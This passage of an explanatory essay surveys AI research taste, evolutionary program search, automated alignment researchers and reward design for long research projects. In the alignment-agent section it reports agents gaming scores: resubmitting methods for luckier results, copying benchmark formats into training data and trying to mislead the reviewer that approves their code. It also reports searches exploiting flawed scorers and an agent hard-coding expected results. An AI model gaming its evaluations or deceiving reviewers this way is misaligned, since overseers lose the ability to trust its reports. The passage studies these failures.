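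Fashion is a more plausible explanation here. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models were much more accurate when the newer idea had won. One version sometimes justified its choice by saying an idea was more recent, although the description gave no date. Mule and colleagues suspect the imbalance in their data caused this, and point out that newer ideas are often better.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

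Expert ratings of proposals are another possible source of training data, but *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how unreliable they can be. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about how to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

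| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution but lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, their lower final scores could be due to chance, but their larger drop was statistically significant on all four measures. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

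Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed a method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, poor measurements and high costs. Some AI ideas had included work that the researchers could not deliver. One included a study with native speakers of several languages, which impressed a reviewer, but the researcher replaced it with automatic scoring to save time and money. Researchers replaced human evaluations in six AI ideas this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

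Newer models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and prompting techniques are a small part of research. But the inflated early ratings came from human experts, so a model that learned from such ratings could become very good at proposing ideas that sound exciting but fail.

### Learning what matters from citations and journals

A model can instead learn from how a field treats finished work. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, in which one paper was cited much more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model was equally accurate on papers from 2025, after the training period, and 88.5% accurate at predicting which of two conference submissions had the better review scores.

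Fashion could explain much of this. A paper on a popular topic collects citations because many people work on that topic, and the topics popular in 2024 were mostly still popular in 2025. Tong and colleagues partly controlled for this by matching some pairs by topic and others by author, institution and date. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models had learned more than broad topics and famous names. They may still have learned which techniques and phrases were fashionable. A tougher test would be to train a model on papers from before 2005 and see whether it could pick out the ones still used today, including those that went unnoticed at first.

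An abstract usually also gives the results, so the model was judging finished papers rather than problems that someone might work on. Tong and colleagues used their trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas, and a panel of three language models preferred its proposals to the untrained version's about 80% of the time. But nobody carried out the ideas, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues, ideas that looked better at first did no better in the end.

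In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced journal articles from eight fields to short pitches that gave only the research question and its theoretical background, not the results. Models then had to predict which of four journal tiers had published each article, so guessing would score 25%. After training on a few thousand examples per field, the best models scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

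In management, the best of the trained models got 59.2% right, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading general-purpose models. The general-purpose models often rated pitches too highly, and six of them never put one in the lowest tier. They may also use the wrong criteria. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do.

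A journal's tier reflects prestige, and a model might learn only which topics are popular at top journals. Gong and colleagues tested how quickly such preferences go out of date by training a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and testing it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Training on the older articles therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that training on recent ones did. This suggests that much of what the model learned lasts longer than a passing fashion, at least in management. The model trained on older articles also rated too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attributed to journals becoming more selective.

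#### Examples worked better than explanations

Gong and colleagues regard this kind of judgment as tacit knowledge that belongs to a whole field. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more than chance, but decades of their decisions have sorted journals into fairly stable tiers. The models also seemed to learn better from examples than from explanations, as one might expect of tacit knowledge. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 40.3% in management, while every model trained directly on the tiers scored at least 55%.

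Wen and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4.1 improved to 77% when it trained on outcomes alone, but did not improve when it also trained on its own written reasoning. Mule and colleagues found that reasoning did slightly worse on their main test and slightly better on tasks from other fields. These results don't rule out that good explanations would help. The explanations Wen and colleagues used came from a model that was barely better than guessing, so there was little to learn from them.

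#### When researchers disagree

Researchers in the same field can also disagree about what is worth doing. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on several of the same pairs. The system scored 0.680 out of 1 at predicting a person's choices before learning anything about them, and 0.693 after learning from 15 of their other choices, with confident choices counting for more in the score. Most of what it could predict was therefore taste the researchers shared, and with ten test pairs per person, the improvement could easily be chance. But a laboratory that gave all its agents the same average taste would risk having them all overlook the same promising but unpopular idea.

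### Why 51% was not parity with Anthropic's researchers

None of these studies follows a researcher through a project, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of single decisions made during research. Anthropic looked through its researchers' Claude Code sessions from early 2026, in which they were investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better in 51% of cases and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

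Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers did badly, so a score of 51% does not show that a model matches them. Suppose two equally skilled people each make a good choice 70% of the time, independently of each other. Among the moments when the first person chose badly, the second will have chosen well in 70%. An equally skilled model could therefore score 70% on such a test, and a model that scored 51% would be clearly worse than the researchers. In practice, a moment that misleads one person will often mislead another, so the score that represents parity could be lower than 70%. Nobody can work out that score from the 129 moments alone.

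Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If detours made up a fifth of a researcher's decisions and strong moves the rest, a model with these two success rates would have the better idea in about 29% of cases (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). Detours would have to make up about two thirds of decisions for it to reach 50%. Some of the models' suggestions in the other 80% or so of strong-move cases may have been just as good as the researcher's. Anthropic could compare people and models more fairly by choosing moments at random and counting ties separately.

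The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins and suggests real progress within five months. The judge may share some of the other models' biases, since they are all versions of Claude, although it didn't always favour their suggestions in the second set. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so some may have had the same weakness as the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested. In every session, a person had already chosen the problem. Anthropic considers people still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

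### What records of failed projects could add

Predicting which of two methods will work seems the easiest part of taste to learn from papers, because papers contain thousands of such comparisons with measured results. Models can also learn what a field values, which is not always what turns out to matter. There is much less evidence on whether they can learn to choose a problem. The pitches in the social science study are the closest test, but each research question had already led to a published article.

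Knowing when to stop is probably the hardest part to learn from papers. Suppose 100 research teams have nothing to show after two months and all decide to continue. Ten eventually succeed and publish, and the other 90 give up without writing a paper. A model trained on the literature learns only about the ten that succeeded. From records of all 100 projects, it would learn that continuing worked 10% of the time, and it might learn what the successful teams had in common. The records could also help it avoid giving up too early, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did when they abandoned a hypothesis after a weak test.

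Creating such records from scratch is expensive. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, the 43 projects in Si and colleagues' study would have cost about $114,000 in pay, not counting computing and reviews. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of completed projects to estimate an idea's chances before anyone spends 100 hours on it. Laboratories already have many records of failure in lab books and abandoned code, and AI companies have logs of their agents' work. The detours in Anthropic's test came from logs like these, and few of those detours would have appeared in a paper.

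Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a good idea can fail through poor execution or, as perhaps with the chemist's thicker coating, faulty equipment. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by asking reviewers to rate how faithfully each project followed the original idea and how good its code was, but ordinary lab books contain no such ratings. Researchers also rarely record in them why they switched approaches, and if Polanyi was right, they often couldn't have explained it.

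## Can evolutionary search make discoveries without sustained reasoning?

A system doesn't need to predict which idea will work if it can try thousands of them with little compute. Evolutionary search with language models does this by keeping a population of programs, asking a language model for variants of some of them, and using an automatic score to choose which variants to build on. Each request is small and self-contained, so the model doesn't need good judgment about ideas or a long memory. Such searches have produced new results in mathematics and computing, but someone must first supply a score that rewards the right thing.

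### One search over three generations

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a scoring program and a simple first solution, often with a fixed skeleton in which only one function may change. In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and prompts a language model to write the next version. It runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score.

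For example, a laboratory might have ten hours on a shared microscope and want to choose the most valuable jobs from a list.

| Job | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 5 |

The skeleton goes through the jobs in order of priority and accepts each one that still fits. The search may change only the priority rule, and the score is the total value of the accepted jobs. The first rule takes the jobs in the order listed, so it accepts A and C and scores 10.

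In the first generation, the language model is given this rule and proposes taking the most valuable jobs first, which selects A and E and scores 14. In the second generation, it proposes taking the shortest jobs first, which selects C, E and D and scores only 12. The search keeps this rule because it is valid and different from the others. In the third generation, the prompt happens to contain both new rules, and the model combines them by ranking jobs by value per hour. This selects E, D and B and scores 19, the highest possible total.

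The last request contained two short rules and their scores, so a fresh copy of the model or a different model could have answered it equally well. The stored programs preserve progress from one generation to the next.

Scoring every step also keeps errors from compounding, as checks between the stages of a long task do. Suppose a discovery takes ten improvements in a row, and the model finds the next one in 1% of its attempts. An unchecked run would then succeed once in 10²⁰ tries, but a search that keeps each improvement would need about 1,000 attempts on average.

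This calculation assumes that the score reflects every improvement and that each step towards the discovery raises it. Often some steps lower the score first, as the shortest-first rule did, so a search also has to preserve variety. FunSearch develops several separate populations of programs, called islands. It periodically clears the worse half and restarts each cleared island with a good program from a surviving one.

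### From a million attempts to 150

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions per dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch evolved a rule for the order in which to add points. Using around a million samples from a language model, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that many dimensions. The rule took the form of a short program that people could read. In a program for a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry that they used to improve the result further.

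Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It uses two models, a fast one for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

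Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that these results matter much. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the new method saves no work for matrices of real numbers. He is more impressed by AlphaEvolve's practical work for Google, including a 1% cut in the time it takes to train Gemini models. He also criticises Google DeepMind for naming only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and for not saying how much human effort and computing the results took.

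Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) later answered part of this criticism in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which reports on all 67 problems they tried, including the failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one fairly simple problem, a run with a cheap language model cost a few dollars and beat the published record.

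In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early programs tend to make large changes and later ones small adjustments.

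The user's knowledge still made a big difference. In one finite geometry problem, the aim was to leave as many points as possible out of a set on a q × q grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out roughly q log q points. After the researchers told it that about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when q is large, it found sets that left out that many. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. They consider it good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

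More recent systems need fewer attempts. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a packing problem, in which 26 circles have to fit into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve saves attempts partly by rejecting programs that are nearly identical to earlier ones, and partly by choosing more carefully which programs to vary. One of its methods gives each program the weight

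w = s / (1 + N)

where s is between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score, and N is the number of variants the search has already made from it. An excellent program with s = 0.9 and nine variants has a weight of 0.09. An average one with s = 0.5 and no variants has a weight of 0.5, so the search is more than five times as likely to pick it. ShinkaEvolve also summarises what has worked every few generations and adds the advice to later prompts, a simple form of written memory.

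The figure of 150 comes from a single problem, and ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve used different language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, with equal budgets, another open system beat ShinkaEvolve and a public imitation of AlphaEvolve on six of nine problems. The best search method probably depends on the problem.

### Training the model on the problem at hand

In all these systems, the language model's weights stay fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which also trains the model while it works on the problem. In each of 50 rounds, the method generates 512 attempts, scores them and adjusts the weights. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500, or 2 cents each. Forgetting, a serious obstacle to other kinds of continual learning, matters little here because the model only has to solve this one problem.

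Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is an attempt's score and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Imagine one model that always scores 5, and another that scores 4 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.6. With β = 1, however, J is 5 for the first model and 7.7 for the second, so training would favour the riskier one.

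Using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, TTT-Discover set records on nearly every problem the researchers tried.

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a GPU program on an A100 chip | 4,531 μs | 2,198 μs |
| The same task on an H100 chip | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs |
| Programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
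| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The gains range from a program that runs twice as fast to a contest score 0.01% higher. On the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve improved the human record by 0.000003, and TTT-Discover then improved on AlphaEvolve's result by 16 times that amount.

These records don't show how much the weight updates contributed, because AlphaEvolve used different models and a different search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran an imitation of AlphaEvolve with the same model and number of attempts, but its long prompts left too little room in the context window, so many answers were cut off. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the TTT-Discover framework and replacing only the weight updates with a written memory of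 lessons from earlier attempts. They conclude that the memory is an effective alternative that uses less compute, at least on the problems they tested, including in runs with the small model Qwen3-8B.

As a middle way, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes training only a small model that suggests changes, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the program. Training on the problem can help, but it is not yet clear when it helps more than good notes would.

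### Research loops that run overnight

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) applies the same idea to AI research in a very simple setup. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for about five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the result is better, restores the old code if it isn't, and then tries another change.

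At this pace, the agent runs about a hundred experiments overnight. *Auto-research*, a blog post by adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours that improved the measure by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the number of examples per training step. The agent also found that one part of the model lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled researchers had overlooked for months. But this was one session, and because the time limit is fixed, the best settings on one machine may not be the best on another. A change that helps in a five-minute run may also do nothing, or do harm, in one that lasts for weeks.

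An autoresearch agent remembers more than FunSearch does. It can build up context over several experiments and analyse what happened, according to *Project Auto-World* (2026). Some versions keep their memory in files. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) records every model it has tried in a table, and usually runs for 50 to 200 rounds. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must read its log at the start of every session.

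However, according to the same study of architecture research, the simple rule of keeping or discarding each change forces the agent into greedy hill climbing and affects which hypotheses it tries. In the microscope example, such an agent would have discarded the shortest-first rule, because 12 is less than 14, and might not have thought of value per hour.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a more ambitious loop. Agents searched for training methods to reduce each of ten ways in which language models misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the results so far, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Every round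 began with a fresh session, and only a memory file and a shared forum carried over.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

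For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

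Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Human guidance on the method didn't seem to be needed, at least for these problems.

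The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the two papers rejected by Kirgis and colleagues' experts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that frequent scores can make up for much of the model's weakness in judging its own progress.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The search had optimised for this audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

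### When the score is slow, wrong or missing

In all of these successes, the solution can be written as a program, and scoring it is fast, takes little compute, and reliably gives better solutions higher scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly attributes the success of autoresearch to a single unambiguous number and a tight time limit for each experiment.

Battery research does not meet the first condition. Each result takes 25 days, so even ShinkaEvolve's 150 attempts would take more than ten years if run one after another, and Bayesian optimization is a better choice. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per attempt, but only by spreading the work over many machines.

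The score also has to reflect partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting touching pairs would score a near miss the same as a complete failure, so they based the score on the distances between cylinders, which led to faster and better results.

An unfaithful score is more dangerous, because the search will exploit its flaws. If the program that scores microscope jobs did not check for repeats, the highest-scoring solution would be to run job E five times, for a value of 25. The study of 67 problems describes real cases of this "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never falling below zero, but the scorer checked it only at separate points, and the search found solutions that violated it between those points.

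The alignment agents did this knowingly. A monitor examined the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting works because scores are noisy. If a method's true score is 30 and random errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten submissions will score about 33 on average. In ten cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their code. Some cases fall into more than one group.

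Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the researchers reported. Scoring the finalists again on new data would remove most of the benefit of lucky repeats. A score that measures the wrong thing is harder to protect against. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others, so Chen and colleagues used several.

The second condition excludes some mathematical work as well as laboratory work. A program from AlphaEvolve output an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Checking it by computer proves that at least 593 spheres fit. According to Davis, the best proven upper limit is 868, and no example could lower it, because that takes an argument about all possible arrangements. AlphaEvolve mainly produces examples, so it can usually help improve only one of the two limits in such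 a problem.

Other systems can sometimes build on the examples that evolutionary search finds. For one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof formalized the proof so that a computer could check it. Reasoning models have since gone further on their own. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's Astra with ten results on longstanding problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Evolutionary search can therefore make some kinds of discoveries without sustained reasoning, but not all.

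### Is choosing the score the real research?

Much AI research appears to meet both conditions. Its experiments are programs, and researchers already judge many of them by prediction error, running time or benchmark results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that a score-driven loop improved all three training methods it started from, with no human help during the search. Kirgis and colleagues list other tasks on which agents beat human experts, such as speeding up the training of small language models. These are real research problems, and better solutions to them are worth a lot of money.

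But Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't use score optimisation to choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise when to start over. In the studies above, people had already done most of this work. In Google DeepMind's summary of AlphaEvolve, a human defines "what" and the system works out "how".

The time it takes to define what the search should optimize varies enormously. The mathematicians usually needed only a few hours, because their field had long agreed on what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed other experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score before they got valid solutions. Finding the right score was a large part of their research, and they could do it only by studying what the search produced.

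In alignment research, the agents made rapid progress on deception and sycophancy, which already had public benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so agents would have nothing to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some alignment tasks are so hard to judge that both people and agents may miss systematic errors. A search on such a task could produce convincing results and leave researchers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

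The objection is weakest in established fields, where one good benchmark can keep agents busy for years, and strongest in new ones. Even there, it would lose force if agents could write good scores themselves. Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but METR's results on model-designed evaluations suggest that current models may not be ready for this. A fair trial would give agents and experienced researchers the same few examples, run the same search on each group's score, and compare the resulting methods on a test neither group had seen.

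## How can research agents be trained when results take months?

Evolutionary search works well when a program can score each attempt within minutes. Reinforcement learning also needs scores, but the first result in the battery chemist's project took 25 days, and nobody could have judged the whole project until four months had passed.

Even then, one verdict would not show which of her decisions deserved credit. Working that out is called credit assignment, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a critical problem in training agents on long tasks. Her success depended heavily on taking apart two short-circuited cells and looking at the coating. A training program given only the outcome would credit every step equally, including her mistake on day 26, when she attributed the loosely clamped cell's better result to chance.

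### Fewer outcomes, each shared by more decisions

Suppose a company can run 1,000 agents at once. In eight weeks they could finish 1,000 eight-week projects or about 2.7 million half-hour tasks. If each outcome is simply success or failure, the average information it carries, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success. An outcome carries a full bit if success and failure are equally likely. If only 2% of projects succeed, it carries about 0.14 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. The 1,000 projects would yield about 141 bits in total, and the half-hour tasks up to 2.7 million, roughly 19,000 times as many.

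The outcome of a long project also depends on more decisions, so the effect of any one decision is harder to detect. If a habit raised the success rate of eight-week projects from 2% to 2.2%, a standard statistical test would need about 80,000 projects with the habit and 80,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. Running them all would take 1,000 agents about 25 years. If a habit raised the success rate of half-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, about 385 tasks with the habit and 385 without it would be enough, and the same agents could finish them all in half an hour.

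A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. With eight attempts and a 2% success rate, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Epoch AI suggests making more attempts, so that at least one is likely to succeed. A 95% chance of that would take about 150 attempts per research question, so the company training the model could cover only six questions in eight weeks.

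Biomedical research adds noise to these problems. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a candidate solution in mathematics is often very easy to check, whereas feedback in biomedicine is sparse, delayed and noisy. Suppose a test detects 80% of real successes but also reports success for 5% of failures. With a 2% success rate, each result would carry about 0.05 bits of information, compared with 0.14 for an error-free test, and three quarters of the reported successes would be false.

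These figures count only the final verdict. The full record of a failed project, such as the one with the cracked coating, contains far more information. Most proposed remedies are meant to turn some of that information into a reward, or to provide one without waiting for the outcome.

### Rewarding individual steps

A reward based only on the final outcome penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that such an attempt may contain many useful actions before the mistake that ruined it. They rewarded each turn of an agent's work separately, and the agent improved earlier and faster on complex search tasks. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes AgentPRM, which rates actions by how promising they are and how much progress they make towards the goal.

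In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to judge each attempt. The judge read the whole record of the attempt, gave an overall score and divided the credit among the turns. When the researchers resumed training from a late checkpoint and spread the credit evenly instead, the scores of the agent being trained collapsed after about 50 training steps.

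Another way to assign credit is to forecast how much progress still lies ahead. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, divided the work between two agents. One reads the project's record and either writes an order for the next investigation or ends the project. The other carries out the order. Only the agent that chooses investigations receives training, so an investigation with hundreds of commands counts as a single decision. The same model learns to forecast V, the improvement it expects from the rest of the project. In simplified form, a decision earns

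credit = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the improvement it brought immediately. Suppose the forecast was 0.3 before the chemist tried a thicker coating. Both cells short-circuited, so r was zero, but the discovery of the cracks raised the forecast to 0.5. The decision would earn a credit of 0.2 although the experiment failed.

Training raised the share of agents' runs that included a test distinguishing between competing ideas from 16.8% to 28.0%, and lowered the share that kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea from 33.5% to 18.8%. A language model judged the runs without knowing which agent had been trained. Samanta and colleagues caution that these judgments don't show which habits caused better results.

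The model learns to make these forecasts from finished projects, so training it still requires waiting for results. Samanta and colleagues could collect 100 training runs in each field because the runs were short, and they have not tested investigations that last hours or days. With few finished projects to learn from, the model would forecast poorly, and an agent could earn credit for steps that only look promising.

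### Scoring the plan instead of the result

A developer can avoid the wait by scoring a research plan before anyone carries it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with a rubric of ten requirements for each goal. They used 6,872 goals for machine learning. Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, wrote a plan of up to 750 words without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against the rubric, and the reward was the fraction of requirements that the plan met without a flaw such as vagueness or a missing justification.

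The grader was no more capable than the writer, but its task was easier because the rubric listed what to look for. In a test with a smaller model, training directly on reference solutions from the papers reduced the share of requirements met from 12.0% to 3.4%, whereas training with rubric rewards raised it to 29.7%.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent a total of 225 hours comparing the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. But on feasibility and clarity, they preferred the original model's plans. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort.

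The grader also became less reliable as training went on. Its scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A laboratory training the strongest available model would have no stronger model to check the grader against, so it would need people to do this.

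Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' preference doesn't show that the preferred plans would produce better research. The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment also looked better than the human ones until people tried them. Rubrics are probably more useful for teaching an agent to avoid known mistakes, such as omitting a control, than for teaching it which hypothesis is right.

Reviewer scores for finished papers have a similar weakness. Falck and colleagues consider such judgments very noisy, with little ground truth to check them against. The AI referees in the shadow evaluations were also too generous, so an agent trained to satisfy them might learn to add caveats when it should redo an experiment.

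### Using projects with known results

Training on past projects avoids the wait because their results are already known. Falck and colleagues made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, each using a copy of a paper with one results figure removed. An agent had to reproduce the missing figure by running the experiment within an hour on a seventh of a GPU. If the original experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version. A judge with access to the code and the real figure scored how well the figures matched, the experimental method, the use of computing power, whether the results supported the paper's claim, and whether the agent had cheated.

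The trained agent, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion weights that delegates programming to GPT-5.5. It was tested on 68 tasks from AI-for-science papers that it had not trained on. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of these tasks. In some of the best cases, Faraday carried out the method that the paper was testing, while a competitor wrote the expected result into its program.

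The same rubric-based judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the results depend heavily on its judgments. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of experts on ten tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 among the experts themselves, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Separately, experts preferred Faraday to both competitors in 29 of 41 cases. The researchers had chosen cases where the judge rated Faraday much higher, so the result doesn't show that experts would prefer it on average.

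Three large machine learning conferences could supply about 36,000 such tasks a year. But some published results are wrong, and a judge that rewards matching the original figure would penalize an agent that honestly fails to reproduce a wrong one. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing highly regarded papers.

Old projects also contain results only for the experiments that people ran. If an agent reading the chemist's records up to day 26 suggested testing the temperature instead, the records couldn't show whether that would have been better. In computational research the agent can run the new experiment, but in a battery laboratory someone would again have to wait 25 days.

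### Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

Researchers often run a small experiment first because they expect it to predict the result of a larger one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls a single early measurement of this kind a proxy metric. A surrogate index combines one or more proxies with background information to predict the long-term outcome.

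Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index to estimate the long-term effects of a treatment. It could also be used to train an agent. A developer would first collect old projects with both early measurements S and a late outcome Y, along with background information X from before the decision. The surrogate index is the average outcome for each combination of these:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

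In a new project, the developer would take the early measurements, calculate μ, and use this prediction as the reward.

Suppose that battery cells that lost 2% of their capacity after five charging cycles had lost 20% after 50, and that cells that lost 0.5% after five had lost 5% after 50. If the pattern is linear, the index is ten times the loss after five cycles. Five cycles take two and a half days, so an agent could get ten times as many rewards in the same period as it would by waiting for 50 cycles.

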